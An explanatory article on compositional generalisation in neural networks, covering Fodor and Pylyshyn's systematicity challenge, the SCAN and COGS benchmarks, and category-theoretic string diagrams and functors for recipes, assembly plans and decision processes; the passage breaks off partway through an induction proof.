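# Compositional generalisation: recombining learned procedures to solve new tasks

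## What it means to solve new tasks by recombining learned parts

Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine familiar procedures in ways one has not practised. People rely on it to understand sentences they have never heard, and programmers rely on it when they chain together functions written and checked separately. Researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections, can acquire it.

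Four procedures on lists of numbers illustrate the ability. *Reverse* puts a list in the opposite order, *double* multiplies every number by two, *drop* removes the first number, and *sum* adds the numbers up. These are the primitive procedures, and doing one after another makes a longer procedure.

The order of the steps often matters. Reversing [1, 2, 3] and then dropping the first number gives [2, 1], but dropping the first number and then reversing gives [3, 2]. For some pairs of steps, the order makes no difference. Reversing the list and doubling each number gives [6, 4, 2] in either order, and the two orders also agree on every other list. An equation like this between two combinations is called a relation. Relations can reveal mistakes even when the correct answer is unknown. If a learner gives different answers for reverse-then-double and double-then-reverse on the same list, at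 least one of them is wrong.

A step can follow another only if it accepts the type of value the other returns. Reverse, double and drop each take a list and return a list, while sum takes a list and returns a single number. None of the four accepts a single number, so sum can only come last. A three-step recipe therefore has three options for each of its first two steps and four for its last, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 recipes. Some of these, such as reverse–double–drop and double–reverse–drop, always give the same result as each other. The count grows quickly with length, reaching 78,732 for recipes of ten steps.

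Suppose a learner practises ten of the 36 recipes and then gets the other 26 right on the first attempt. This is compositional generalisation, and the interesting question is exactly which untried recipes the learner should get right.

### Compositional closure and the definition

We can't reasonably expect a learner that has never seen *sum* to give the right answer for a recipe containing it. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) turns this intuition into a definition. The definition uses a language, which is a set of expressions, and a syntax, which assigns each expression a parse showing how rules build it from its smallest parts. The compositional closure of a training set Σ, written Σ*, is the set of all expressions in the language whose parses use only parts and rules that occur in the parses of Σ's members.

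For the lists, the parts are the four primitive procedures and the rule is "do this, then that". Two training recipes, reverse-then-double and drop-then-sum, contain all four parts and the rule, so their closure includes all 36 three-step recipes and every longer one. Without the second recipe, the closure contains only recipes built from reverse and double, which include eight of the 36. If the learner sees the four procedures only one at a time, it never sees the rule, and the closure is no bigger than the training set.

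Write ∇ for the correct answers and M for the model. Duneau's definition has M compositionally generalising from Σ, relative to a given syntax, when two conditions hold:

1. The correct answers are themselves compositional. There is some way of giving a meaning to every part and every rule such that combining these meanings yields the right answer for every expression. (Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving assignment a functor.)
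2. If M agrees with ∇ on all of Σ, then M agrees with ∇ on all of Σ*. In symbols, M|Σ = ∇|Σ implies M|Σ* = ∇|Σ*.

The definition is relative to a given syntax, so the choice of syntax affects which models pass. If a syntax treated each whole recipe as a single indivisible part, the closure would equal the training set and every model would pass. The second condition applies only if a model succeeds on the training set, so a model that fails there satisfies it automatically. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to check training accuracy separately.

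Real models are seldom perfect, so Duneau also proposed a graded version for yes-or-no tasks. Let A be the familiar set and B the new combinations. The compositionality factor is the drop in accuracy from A to B, or zero if there is no drop, and the score is (1 − 2 × factor) × accuracy on A. A model that gets 95% on A and 75% on B has a factor of 0.2 and a score of 0.57. A less accurate model that gets 70% on both sets has a factor of 0 and a higher score, 0.70.

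Ordinary generalisation is weaker than compositional generalisation. Machine learning usually measures it by testing on new examples from the same source as the training data. A network that has trained on all 36 recipes with thousands of lists, and then handles new lists, has generalised in this sense without meeting a new combination. Memorisation is weaker still. A table that stores every training recipe with its answer is perfect on Σ and has no entry for anything else. In transfer by further training, the learner fails on the new combinations at first and succeeds after a little extra training on them. That can be very useful, but it moves some of the new combinations into the training set, so the result measures how quickly the learner learns.

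### An old principle about language

The first condition in the definition, that the correct answers be compositional, comes from the study of meaning. Under the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. This is often called "Frege's principle", although the logician Gottlob Frege never explicitly stated it.

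In 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical reading, which Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, set out rule by rule. Suppose a syntactic rule F joins expressions α and β into a larger expression F(α, β). Then there must be a matching rule G for meanings, such that

meaning of F(α, β) = G(meaning of α, meaning of β).

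A map with this property for every rule is a homomorphism, meaning that it preserves structure. In the list example, F joins two recipes with the word "then", and G performs one operation and passes its result to the next. Joining the recipes with F and interpreting the whole gives the same procedure as interpreting each recipe and joining the resulting operations with G.

The principle of compositionality rules out almost nothing by itself. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) cite Theo Janssen's proof that any set of expressions can be assigned any meanings without violating the principle, if the syntax can be chosen freely. Claims about compositionality therefore have content only once the parts and rules are specified, and people disagree about both for natural languages. Idioms are a standard difficulty. In *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI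 Models*, Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) give the example of "it's raining cats and dogs", which becomes nonsense when translated word by word.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Montague's reading concerns languages, but in 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the same structure to argue about minds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued against connectionism, which tries to explain thought by networks of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. They defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer.

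Two of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments concern the ability to handle new combinations. The first starts from productivity, the ability to handle ever longer combinations. Speakers can in principle understand an unbounded number of sentences with finite means, and the way to do this is to build long expressions out of shorter ones. Connectionists rejected the claim that people are productive in this sense. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow other nested sentences, such as the nursery-rhyme chain of dog, cat and rat that ends at Jack's house. Still, they were willing to leave the matter open because they thought a second argument reached the same conclusion from a weaker premise.

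The second argument is about systematicity, the handling of new combinations of known parts:

1. Linguistic ability is systematic. There are no native speakers of English who can say that John loves the girl but have no idea how to say that the girl loves John.
2. Thought is systematic too, since understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses.
3. This needs an explanation, and the only one on offer is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. If each thought were a single unstructured symbol, having one would no more bring the other with it than understanding "rabbit" brings an understanding of "tree".
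4. Connectionist representations lack parts in this sense. One unit can excite or inhibit another, but no unit is a constituent of another.
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts. At most, a network could be the machinery on which a system of symbols runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that the abilities to understand "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are "intrinsically connected". They did not predict that networks would get the second sentence wrong, and they accepted that networks can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs. They contrasted mastering a grammar with memorising an enormous phrase book. The phrase book might contain both sentences, but a reader could learn one without the other, so knowing both would be luck. Someone who has mastered a grammar in which a noun phrase, a transitive verb and a noun phrase make a sentence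 cannot accept one of the two and reject the other.

So they were asking for a guarantee, which a network that happens to succeed does not provide. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a system of structured symbols is no alternative to the classical view.

Replies came quickly. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, disputed premise 4, arguing that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure inside networks. Others built networks as counterexamples, although *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. A much later reply trained a network on many small grammars until it learned to compose.

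Premise 1 is also less secure than it looks. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) notes that languages have many patterns that extend to some words but not others. Duneau observes that "The telephone box duelled on the Martian sous-chef" obeys the grammar but makes sense only to a reader willing to treat a telephone box as a person. People are systematic, but perhaps not without exception. If there are exceptions, a system guaranteed to be systematic in every case would be more systematic than people are.

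Requiring a guarantee makes compositional generalisation easier to disprove than to confirm by experiment. One failure anywhere in the closure is enough to show that a model lacks it, but a model that passes a test has only succeeded on a finite sample, which may have missed the cases where it fails.

### SCAN

For most of the following thirty years the experiments were small and the results mixed. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) restarted the argument with SCAN, a test set in which a network translates simple English commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, and a short set of rules determines the correct sequence of actions for each command.

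They tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time, and ran each configuration five times per experiment. With a random 80% of the commands used for training and the other 20% for testing, the best configuration got 99.8% of the test commands right. One of their configurations got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. This was ordinary generalisation. Even in much sparser samples, nearly all the building blocks of the test commands had appeared several times in training.

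In one experiment, Lake and Baroni then trained networks on every command that needs up to 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which need 24 to 48. Every word and every way of combining words had appeared in training. The best network got 20.8% right, mostly on the shortest of the new action sequences. Networks can fail this kind of test by stopping too early, so Lake and Baroni also forced the output to the correct length. The best score rose to 60.2%, so stopping early explained much of the failure, but not all of it.

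The other experiment came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's thought experiment. In training, the network saw "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations, but "jump" only as a one-word command. It then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice", and its best accuracy was 1.2%. When "turn left" was the command shown only on its own, the best accuracy was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the left-turn action still occurs throughout the training data, since "walk left" means turning left and then walking, whereas the jumping action occurred only in response to "jump" by itself.

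Even the 90% was odd, because one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first but not the second. Like a phrase book, the network covered some commands and missed others closely related to them.

The 1.2% score on composed "jump" commands may partly reflect missing evidence. These commands lie in the compositional closure of the training set only because the syntax classes "jump" with "walk" as the same type of word, and nothing in the training data shows this. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some composed "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network learned well from few examples,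 but its accuracy rose gradually, whereas a learner with a rule such as "*x* twice means do *x*, then do *x* again" would have gone straight to full marks. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would manage without the extra examples, though they did not test any people in this study.

### Five tests in place of one

A single accuracy figure combines several abilities that a model might have separately. Hupkes and colleagues measured these abilities with five separate tests on an artificial language of string operations similar to reverse, double and drop. In an input such as "reverse echo A B C", the inner operation applies first. *Echo* repeats the last letter, giving A B C C, and *reverse* turns that into C C B A. They compared a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring items step by step, while a Transformer, the design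 behind today's large language models, relates all positions in the input to one another directly.

Hupkes and colleagues define systematicity as handling pairs of operations that never occurred directly together in training. They removed four pairs from the training data, including *swap* applied to the output of *repeat*. *Repeat* turns A B C into A B C A B C, and *swap* then exchanges the first and last letters to give C B C A B A. All three networks did much worse on the held-out pairs than on ordinary test items. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to treat common pairs of operations as single chunks, which works well for familiar pairs but not for new ones.

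Productivity is the ability to handle expressions longer than those seen in training. In the list example, the learner practises recipes of up to three steps and then faces one of ten. In the productivity test, the training expressions contained at most eight operations and the test expressions at least nine.

Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the output unchanged. For example, a translation should stay the same when "aubergine" becomes "eggplant". Hupkes and colleagues gave four of the operations a second name and checked whether the output stayed the same, correct or not, when one name replaced the other. When both names occurred equally often and in similar contexts, the Transformer and the convolutional network nearly always gave the same output for both. When the new name occurred only in very short expressions, consistency fell, and the remaining matches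 were mostly cases where both answers were correct. Where at least one answer was wrong, the Transformer's two outputs matched only 34% of the time, so it had mostly learned the two names as separate words rather than as synonyms.

A test of localism checks whether a model computes a whole expression by way of its parts. In arithmetic, for example, 14 − (2 + 3) gives the same result as 14 − 5. Hupkes and colleagues made each network compute the innermost operation, put its answer back into the expression, and continue outwards. They then compared the final result with the network's answer to the whole expression at once, and the two matched about half the time. In their typical example of a mismatch, a model can compute "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", which is the same problem with the first step already done. No operation in training had received more than five letters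 directly, and the recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero at six. This is odd on the classical view, because the network solved the whole expression but failed on a step within it.

Localism is a controversial ideal for natural language. "Grass is green" and "grass reflects light in the 550 nanometre range" may describe the same fact, yet Mary can believe the first and not the second. The meaning of a sentence that begins "Mary believes that" therefore seems to depend on more than the meaning of the clause that follows.

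Overgeneralisation is applying a rule where there is an exception, as children do when they say "goed". Hupkes and colleagues tested for it by adding exceptions to the training data, so that the answer to "reverse echo A B C" was A B C C instead of C C B A. A network that gives the rule-based answer to an exception has made a mistake, but the mistake is also evidence that it had formed a rule. At the peak, the Transformer gave the rule-based answer to 88% of the exceptions. The amount of overgeneralisation depended on how rare the exceptions were. When they made up 0.5% of an operation's occurrences, the networks learned them with hardly any overgeneralisation.

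| Test | What counts | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test items | correct answers | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | correct answers | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | correct answers | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, similar contexts | same output for both names | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, short expressions only | same output for both names | 60% | 58% | 90% |
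| Localism | same output step by step and at once | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | rule-based answers at the peak | 68% | 79% | 88% |

Hupkes and colleagues warn against judging the three designs by the columns, since they did not tune the networks and other settings might give different numbers. Comparing the rows is more informative, because it shows that a network that scores 92% on ordinary items can drop to 50% on longer ones, and that a network can treat synonyms almost identically yet fail to work through an input part by part.

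### COGS

SCAN and the string operations are toy languages. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the question closer to English. Their networks translate a sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

Each x stands for a thing or event and is numbered by the position of the word that introduces it, counting from zero. The star marks "the", the agent is the one who eats, and the theme is what gets eaten. In the training data, "hedgehog" occurs in only one sentence, as the subject. The test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where the hedgehog must be labelled as the theme.

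There are 21 such cases with 1,000 test sentences each. Most involve lexical generalisation, where a known word appears in a new position, as with the hedgehog. Others involve structural generalisation, where a known phrase structure appears in a new position. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". In another structural case, clauses nest up to two deep in training and between three and twelve deep in the test.

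Two kinds of recurrent network and a Transformer scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but 16–35% on the 21 cases, and structural generalisation was the harder kind. When Kim and Linzen retrained the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, accuracy on the new combinations varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed. The design and the data therefore did not fully determine how a network handled new combinations, and a design that leaves the outcome partly to chance does not provide what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

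These scores come from small networks trained from scratch on only the test sets' own training examples. Later work has improved on them, and Moisio and colleagues trace much of the gap between lexical and structural generalisation to how few kinds of construction the original training sentences contained.

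## Writing procedures down as diagrams

The definition of compositional generalisation depends on a choice of syntax, which is hard to settle for a natural language. Somebody has already set down the steps of a recipe, an assembly plan, a communication protocol or an office workflow, and category theory, the mathematics of composition, offers one syntax for all these procedures. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in 1945 to unify constructions from different areas of mathematics (Coecke and Paquette, 2009, *Categories for the practising physicist*).

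### Types and arrows

Selinger (2009), in *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories*, defines a category by four ingredients:

- a collection of types, such as "list" or "raw potato" (Selinger calls them objects);
- arrows, each running from one type to another, where f: A → B turns an A into a B;
- for each type A an identity arrow 1_A, which does nothing to A;
- composition, which combines f: A → B and g: B → C into "f then g", written here as f ; g. The output type of the first arrow has to match the input type of the second.

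Composition satisfies two laws. Doing nothing before or after f is the same as doing f alone, so 1_A ; f = f = f ; 1_B. The grouping of steps doesn't matter either, so (f ; g) ; h = f ; (g ; h).

Coecke and Paquette explain these ideas with vegetables. Boiling is an arrow from raw potato to cooked potato, and salting is an arrow from cooked potato to spiced cooked potato. "Dirty" and "clean" are states of a raw potato, so they don't need types of their own. They treat two cooking processes as equal when they have the same effect on every state, but note that someone who also cares about the brand of the pan needs a stricter notion of equality. The person writing procedures down therefore has to choose when two of them count as the same.

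The four list procedures fit this pattern, with two types (list and number) and four primitive steps. A collection of types and steps like this is called a signature. It generates a free category, which contains everything the steps can build and satisfies no equations beyond the two laws. In the free category for lists, there is one arrow from list to list for every finite sequence of reverse, double and drop, including the empty one, and one arrow from list to number for every such sequence followed by sum. The only arrow from number to number is the identity, and there are no arrows from number to list. The 36 three-step recipes are among these arrows.

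The free category treats reverse-then-double and double-then-reverse as different arrows because nothing in the signature makes them equal. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) describes how to add equations and treat two procedures as the same if applying the equations anywhere inside one turns it into the other. The main equations for lists are that doubling can be swapped with reversing or with dropping, and that reversing twice does nothing. Together, these three equations reduce the 36 three-step recipes to 21 different procedures. Some of the "new" recipes in a test may therefore be equivalent to practised ones, so a learner that knows the equations has less to generalise to than the raw count suggests.

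### Doing things side by side

A cook can boil a potato while frying a carrot. To describe this, a monoidal category adds a second way of combining things. A ⊗ B is the type of having both an A and a B, and the type I stands for having nothing. If f turns A into B and h turns D into E, then f ⊗ h turns A ⊗ D into B ⊗ E by doing f to one while doing h to the other. Side-by-side combination has its own versions of the two earlier laws, and the interchange law connects it with "then":

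(f ; g) ⊗ (h ; k) = (f ⊗ h) ; (g ⊗ k).

In Coecke and Paquette's cooking example, f is boiling the potato, g is salting it, h is frying the carrot and k is peppering it. The left side of the law describes two sequences done in parallel, boiling then salting the potato and frying then peppering the carrot. On the right side, the cook boils the potato while frying the carrot, then salts the potato while peppering the carrot. Under the law, these are the same procedure.

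It also follows that the order of independent steps makes no difference. Setting two of the steps in the law to "do nothing" gives f ⊗ h = (f ⊗ 1_D) ; (1_B ⊗ h), which is boiling first and frying second. Setting the other two to "do nothing" gives f ⊗ h = (1_A ⊗ h) ; (f ⊗ 1_E), which is frying first. The law applies only where the types line up (*Normalization for planar string diagrams and a quadratic equivalence algorithm*, 2018). If salting the potato used up some of the fat from the carrot's pan, the work would no longer separate into two strands.

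Ingredients on a worktop can also change places, so a symmetric monoidal category has a reversible swap from A ⊗ B to B ⊗ A. Román (2023) shows in *Monoidal Context Theory* that if we instead declared A ⊗ B equal to B ⊗ A, and f ⊗ h equal to h ⊗ f, we could no longer tell two lists apart. Reversing one list and doubling the other would be the same procedure as reversing and doubling the first and leaving the second alone.

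### String diagrams

A string diagram draws each type as a wire and each step as a box, with the step's inputs entering on one side and its outputs leaving on the other. Joining the output wires of one box to the input wires of the next means doing one step and then the other, and placing boxes one above the other means doing one step while doing the other. A bare wire is an identity, and crossed wires are a swap. According to *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (Waseem, 2024), the physicist Roger Penrose invented the notation to keep track of indices in calculations, and Günter Hotz invented it independently for digital circuits. André Joyal and Ross Street connected it formally to categories in the 1990s.

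Both sides of the interchange law give the same drawing, with two rows of two boxes each. The brackets in the formula only record the order in which someone assembled the drawing. The laws about brackets and identities also hold automatically in a drawing.

By a theorem, two expressions are equal under the laws of symmetric monoidal categories if and only if their diagrams match, meaning that their boxes and wires pair off with the same labels and connections. Piedeleu and Zanasi quote the slogan "only the connectivity matters". Without swaps, two diagrams match when the first can be deformed into the second on the page without crossing wires. *Normalization for planar string diagrams* gives an algorithm that checks this in time at most quadratic in the diagram's size.

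The theorem covers only equations that follow from the general laws, not relations particular to lists or to cooking.

### A recipe as a free category

Román's example is crema di mascarpone, a dessert cream. It has ten types of ingredient and seven primitive steps:

| Step | Takes | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| crack | egg | white, shell, yolk |
| beat | yolk, yolk, sugar | paste |
| stir | paste, mascarpone | thick paste |
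| whisk | white, white | whisked whites |
| fold | whisked whites, thick paste | crema |
| swap | yolk, white | white, yolk |
| discard | shell | nothing |

Joyal and Street proved that the string diagrams made from these boxes form the free monoidal category over the signature. The recipe is one arrow in this category, from two eggs, sugar and mascarpone to crema. The category also contains procedures that cookbooks don't usually list, such as making two batches side by side.

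Román also writes the recipe as a short program in which every wire has a name. The first line cracks egg 1 into white 1, shell 1 and yolk 1, and later lines use these names as inputs. Román proves that such programs and the diagrams are equivalent notations, provided that neighbouring lines can be swapped when neither uses the other's results. The diagram shows which lines these are. Both eggs must be cracked first because whisking needs both whites and beating needs both yolks. Whisking can then come before beating, between beating and stirring, or after stirring, and folding comes last. Since the eggs can be cracked in either order, a single cook can carry out the recipe in six orders, all of which are the same arrow.

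The choice of types determines which mistakes the syntax rules out. *Crema di Mascarpone*, a tutorial for DisCoPy, a Python library that draws and composes such diagrams, has a simpler version in which whisked and unwhisked egg whites have the same type. A procedure that never whisks the whites is therefore well formed. Román's version rules out this procedure because folding accepts only whisked whites.

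### Assembling LEGO

In *String Diagrams for Assembly Planning*, Master, Patterson and colleagues (2019) let a computer draw the diagrams. A wire stands for a sub-assembly, a set of bricks already joined together, and a box stands for joining two sub-assemblies that share no bricks. A plan is a diagram that starts with all the single bricks and ends with the whole model.

The system derives a plan from a digital design file that lists each brick's type, position and rotation but not which bricks touch. It first infers the connections, treating two bricks as connected if the top of one is level with the bottom of the other and their outlines overlap when seen from above. This produces a graph with a node for each brick and an edge for each connection. The sequential planner sorts the edges in an order consistent with building upwards and, for each edge, joins the two sub-assemblies it links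 unless they are already one piece. The parallel planner first splits the graph into clusters of closely connected bricks, plans each cluster separately, and then treats each sub-plan as a single box in a larger plan.

Master and colleagues tried both planners on Columns, a temple-like model of 77 bricks, and House, an irregular model of 86 bricks. They simulated construction in the video game Minecraft, where each worker can perform one operation per step. The table shows how many steps each plan took.

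| Workers | Columns, sequential | Columns, parallel | House, sequential | House, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| 4 | 33 | 30 | 69 | 36 |
| 8 | 25 | 19 | 65 | 26 |
| 16 | 23 | 17 | 65 | 21 |

With 16 workers, the parallel plan finished the house about three times as fast as the sequential plan. The speedup was smaller for the temple because its four identical columns already let workers build side by side under the sequential plan. A single worker was slightly slower with the parallel plan, since joining two loose bricks means first setting one on the ground.

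The speed-up came from the clustering, an ordinary graph algorithm. The diagrams provided a common format for both plans and a way to hide a sub-plan inside a box without changing what the whole plan builds. Master and colleagues prove that the construction plans for a given model form a symmetric monoidal category, so plans that fit together by type always combine into another plan. However, they note that some valid plans will not be physically feasible. A plan might, for example, join a wall to the underside of a finished roof with no room to slide it in.

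### Petri nets

The proof about LEGO plans uses Petri nets, an older way of describing processes. Statebox (2019), a project to build a programming language on them, dates their invention to 1939, when Carl Adam Petri wanted to model chemical reactions. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that consume tokens from some places and produce tokens in others. A transition can fire only when each input place holds enough tokens. In the net for the mascarpone recipe, each type of ingredient is a place and each step is a transition. With two tokens in the "egg" place, the crack transition can fire twice, which leaves two tokens each in "white", "shell" and "yolk".

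The net's current state is the number of tokens in each place. A string diagram also shows which token went where. Vladimiro Sassone proved that every Petri net gives rise to a symmetric monoidal category whose arrows are the net's possible runs. Master and colleagues apply this result to the net whose places are the possible sub-assemblies.

Some standard questions about Petri nets matter for codified processes. One is reachability, whether some sequence of firings leads from one state to another. In categorical terms, this means asking whether any arrow exists between two types. Another is whether a net can deadlock, reaching a state in which nothing more can fire. For example, a cook who starts the mascarpone with one egg reaches a deadlock because whisking needs two whites. Adding logical conditions to the arcs, or transitions that fire only when a place is empty, makes nets more expressive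 but can make these questions much harder or even impossible to answer, so Statebox keeps its nets simple.

### Diagrams with holes

Some written procedures, such as "prepare the base, add a filling of your choice, then bake", leave a gap for another procedure to fill. Román's thesis develops an algebra for such incomplete processes, which look like string diagrams with holes. A hole has input and output wires, and any diagram with matching wires can fill it.

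Román mainly uses them to describe communication between several parties. In the one-time pad, an encryption scheme that uses a random key only once, Alice sends Bob a message that Eve tries to read. Each party's part of the protocol is incomplete, because it sends something out, waits, and continues with whatever comes back. Román's rules for combining the parts connect each sending step to a receiving step and let the parties' steps interleave, as long as each party's own steps stay in order.

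Some procedures, such as the SCAN command "twice", take another procedure as an ordinary input, whereas a hole is a gap in a drawing. A diagram with two holes in a row comes close to "twice", but nothing forces both holes to receive the same filling. That requires a wire that carries a procedure and a step that copies it. Reader and Di Giorgio's *String Diagrams for Closed Symmetric Monoidal Categories* draws such wires with special brackets and proves that equality of diagrams still matches equality under the laws. The copying step has to be added separately.

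### Gluing decision problems together

A robot arm has to choose its movements, and unlike the steps of a recipe, they may not have known results. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state after each action, and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if following it yields as much reward as possible over time.

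Bakirtzis, Savvas and colleagues (2024), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, build a category in which each object is a whole decision process. An arrow from one process to another maps states to states and actions to actions, preserving transition probabilities and rewards. If two processes share a part, a construction called a pushout glues them along that part and adds nothing else. Picking up a block and then stacking it becomes a chain of processes glued end to end, in which the states that complete one task also belong to the next.

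Suppose a robot has learned an optimal policy for each process in the chain. Following them in turn is optimal for the whole chain under two conditions:

1. The chain moves forward. Once the robot has completed a task, no available action takes it out of the completed states and back into that task.
2. The best action for the task at hand is also the best action in view of everything that comes later. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this monotonicity.

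They acknowledge that the second condition is demanding, and give a counterexample in which an agent on a grid must get close to two places equally far from its starting point. The quickest route to the first may leave the agent in a poor position to reach the second.

They tested the approach on a simulated robot arm with four jobs: lifting a block, stacking blocks, fitting a nut over a pole, and moving a soda can into a bin. They split each job into sub-tasks, such as reaching and lifting, and trained a separate policy for each sub-task. For comparison, they trained a single policy on each whole job with the same rewards. The separate policies reached 100% success at lifting after 150,000 training steps, compared with about 225,000 for the single policy. On stacking, the separate policies exceeded 90% success, while the single policy struggled to reach 50%.

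These results support splitting the job into sub-tasks, but they are weaker evidence about category theory. The researchers chose the sub-tasks by hand and gave each policy only the measurements it needed, which for lifting included the heights of the hand and block and the opening of the gripper. They did not compare their method with another way of splitting the job. The theory contributes the pair of conditions under which separately learned policies can be safely combined.

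### Where the diagrams stop working

**Hidden side effects.** The interchange law lets independent steps swap order, but steps that look independent may not be. Printing "hello" and printing "world" share no inputs, yet their order changes what appears on the page. Román builds on Alan Jeffrey's idea of adding a wire, the "runtime", that every step with a side effect must take in and pass on. The wire fixes the order of any two such steps, and Román proves that the resulting diagrams capture exactly the equations that still hold. This method handles side effects if the author of the procedure knows about them. If two dishes need different temperatures and the recipe doesn't mention that they share an oven, the diagram still lets the cook bake both at once.

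**Steps whose meaning depends on context.** Bakirtzis and colleagues saved a lot of training by reusing the reaching and lifting skills from the single-block job for stacking, but the final success rate was lower than when they trained from scratch. The hand sometimes got stuck on the second block, because the lifting policy's measurements describe only the hand and the block it is lifting. Further training on the new situation is one remedy, and it quickly adapted the lifting skill to a soda can. Another is to put the context into the type, so that "block with another beside it" gets its own wire. But every new type narrows what the old steps apply to. If every situation had its own type, no practised step would fit a new situation, and the compositional closure would shrink to what the learner had already practised. The model works only when a few types cover most of the relevant context.

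A diagram specifies which steps depend on which, but not when they happen. Suppose boiling a potato takes 20 minutes and salting it takes one, while peeling a carrot takes one minute and frying it takes 20. Two cooks working independently finish in 21 minutes, but if each must wait for the other between the first and second steps, they need 40. Under the interchange law, these are the same procedure, so the formula alone does not determine how long the work takes. If each box is given a duration, the shortest possible time is the length of the slowest chain of boxes. Master and colleagues add a separate scheduling stage, which puts the steps in a definite order for however many workers are available. Deadlines also require time limits on the wires. If whisked egg whites collapse after ten minutes, for example, neither the diagram nor the durations prevent a cook from whisking them an hour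 early.

**Chance and failure halfway.** Ordinary algebra can reuse a result freely, but in a diagram copying is a visible step, and its position matters. Tossing one coin and writing the result down twice isn't the same as tossing two coins. Román allows for steps that may also fail to finish by letting the probabilities of a step's outcomes add up to less than one. If f(y | x) is the probability that step f turns x into y, then two steps in sequence combine as

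(f ; g)(z | x) = Σ_y f(y | x) · g(z | y),

which adds up the probabilities of every route from x to z. If whisking succeeds 90% of the time and beating succeeds 95% of the time, independently, both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This extension predicts how often a procedure will fail, but the missing 14.5% doesn't show what is left on the worktop afterwards. Recovery needs further types, such as "broken paste", and steps that start from them. Bakirtzis and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulator by sending the robot back to the start after a failure. A cook can't put an egg back together.

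**Tacit skill.** Coecke and Paquette remark that chefs rely on intuition rather than calculating with the interchange law, but that an android learning to cook would have to be taught it. That law is easy to write down, but much of a chef's other knowledge lies inside the boxes. "Fold" in the mascarpone recipe has exact inputs and outputs, but nothing in the diagram distinguishes folding gently from stirring until the foam collapses. A more detailed diagram could break the box into smaller movements, but these are boxes too, and eventually some box must rely on a skill that no diagram describes. For the robot arm, that skill was a learned policy. The diagram for lifting a block has only two boxes, reach and lift, and learning to carry them out took 150,000 training steps.

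## Functors: models that respect how procedures combine

A string diagram shows how steps connect but doesn't specify what fills the boxes. The box labelled "whisk" could stand for a cook, a machine or a few lines of a simulation. A functor fills boxes that share a label in the same way, so the behaviour of a whole diagram follows from the behaviour of its boxes and how they connect.

Formally, a functor F from a category C to a category D sends each type A to a type F(A), and each arrow f: A → B to an arrow F(f): F(A) → F(B), such that

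F(1_A) = 1_F(A) and F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g).

A functor maps doing nothing to doing nothing, and mapping a combined process gives the same result as mapping each part and then combining the results. Phillips and Wilson (2016), in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, give the example of counting letters. Strings of letters form a category with one type, in which composition is joining two strings end to end. Numbers form another, in which composition is addition. Counting letters is a functor from strings to numbers. The empty string has no letters, "cat" has three, "fish" has four, and "catfish" has seven. Counting *different* letters is not a functor, because "cat" has three and "catcat" also has three, not six.

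### Checking the parts is enough

In the list example, the functor starts from the free category of recipes and ends in the category of sets and functions. The correct answers ∇ form such a functor, which sends "list" to the set of all lists of numbers and "reverse" to the function that reverses a list. Suppose a model M is also a functor with the same sets, and that it agrees with ∇ on the four primitive procedures. Then it agrees with ∇ on every recipe, by induction on the recipe's length:

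1. On the empty recipe, both M and ∇ do nothing, so they agree.
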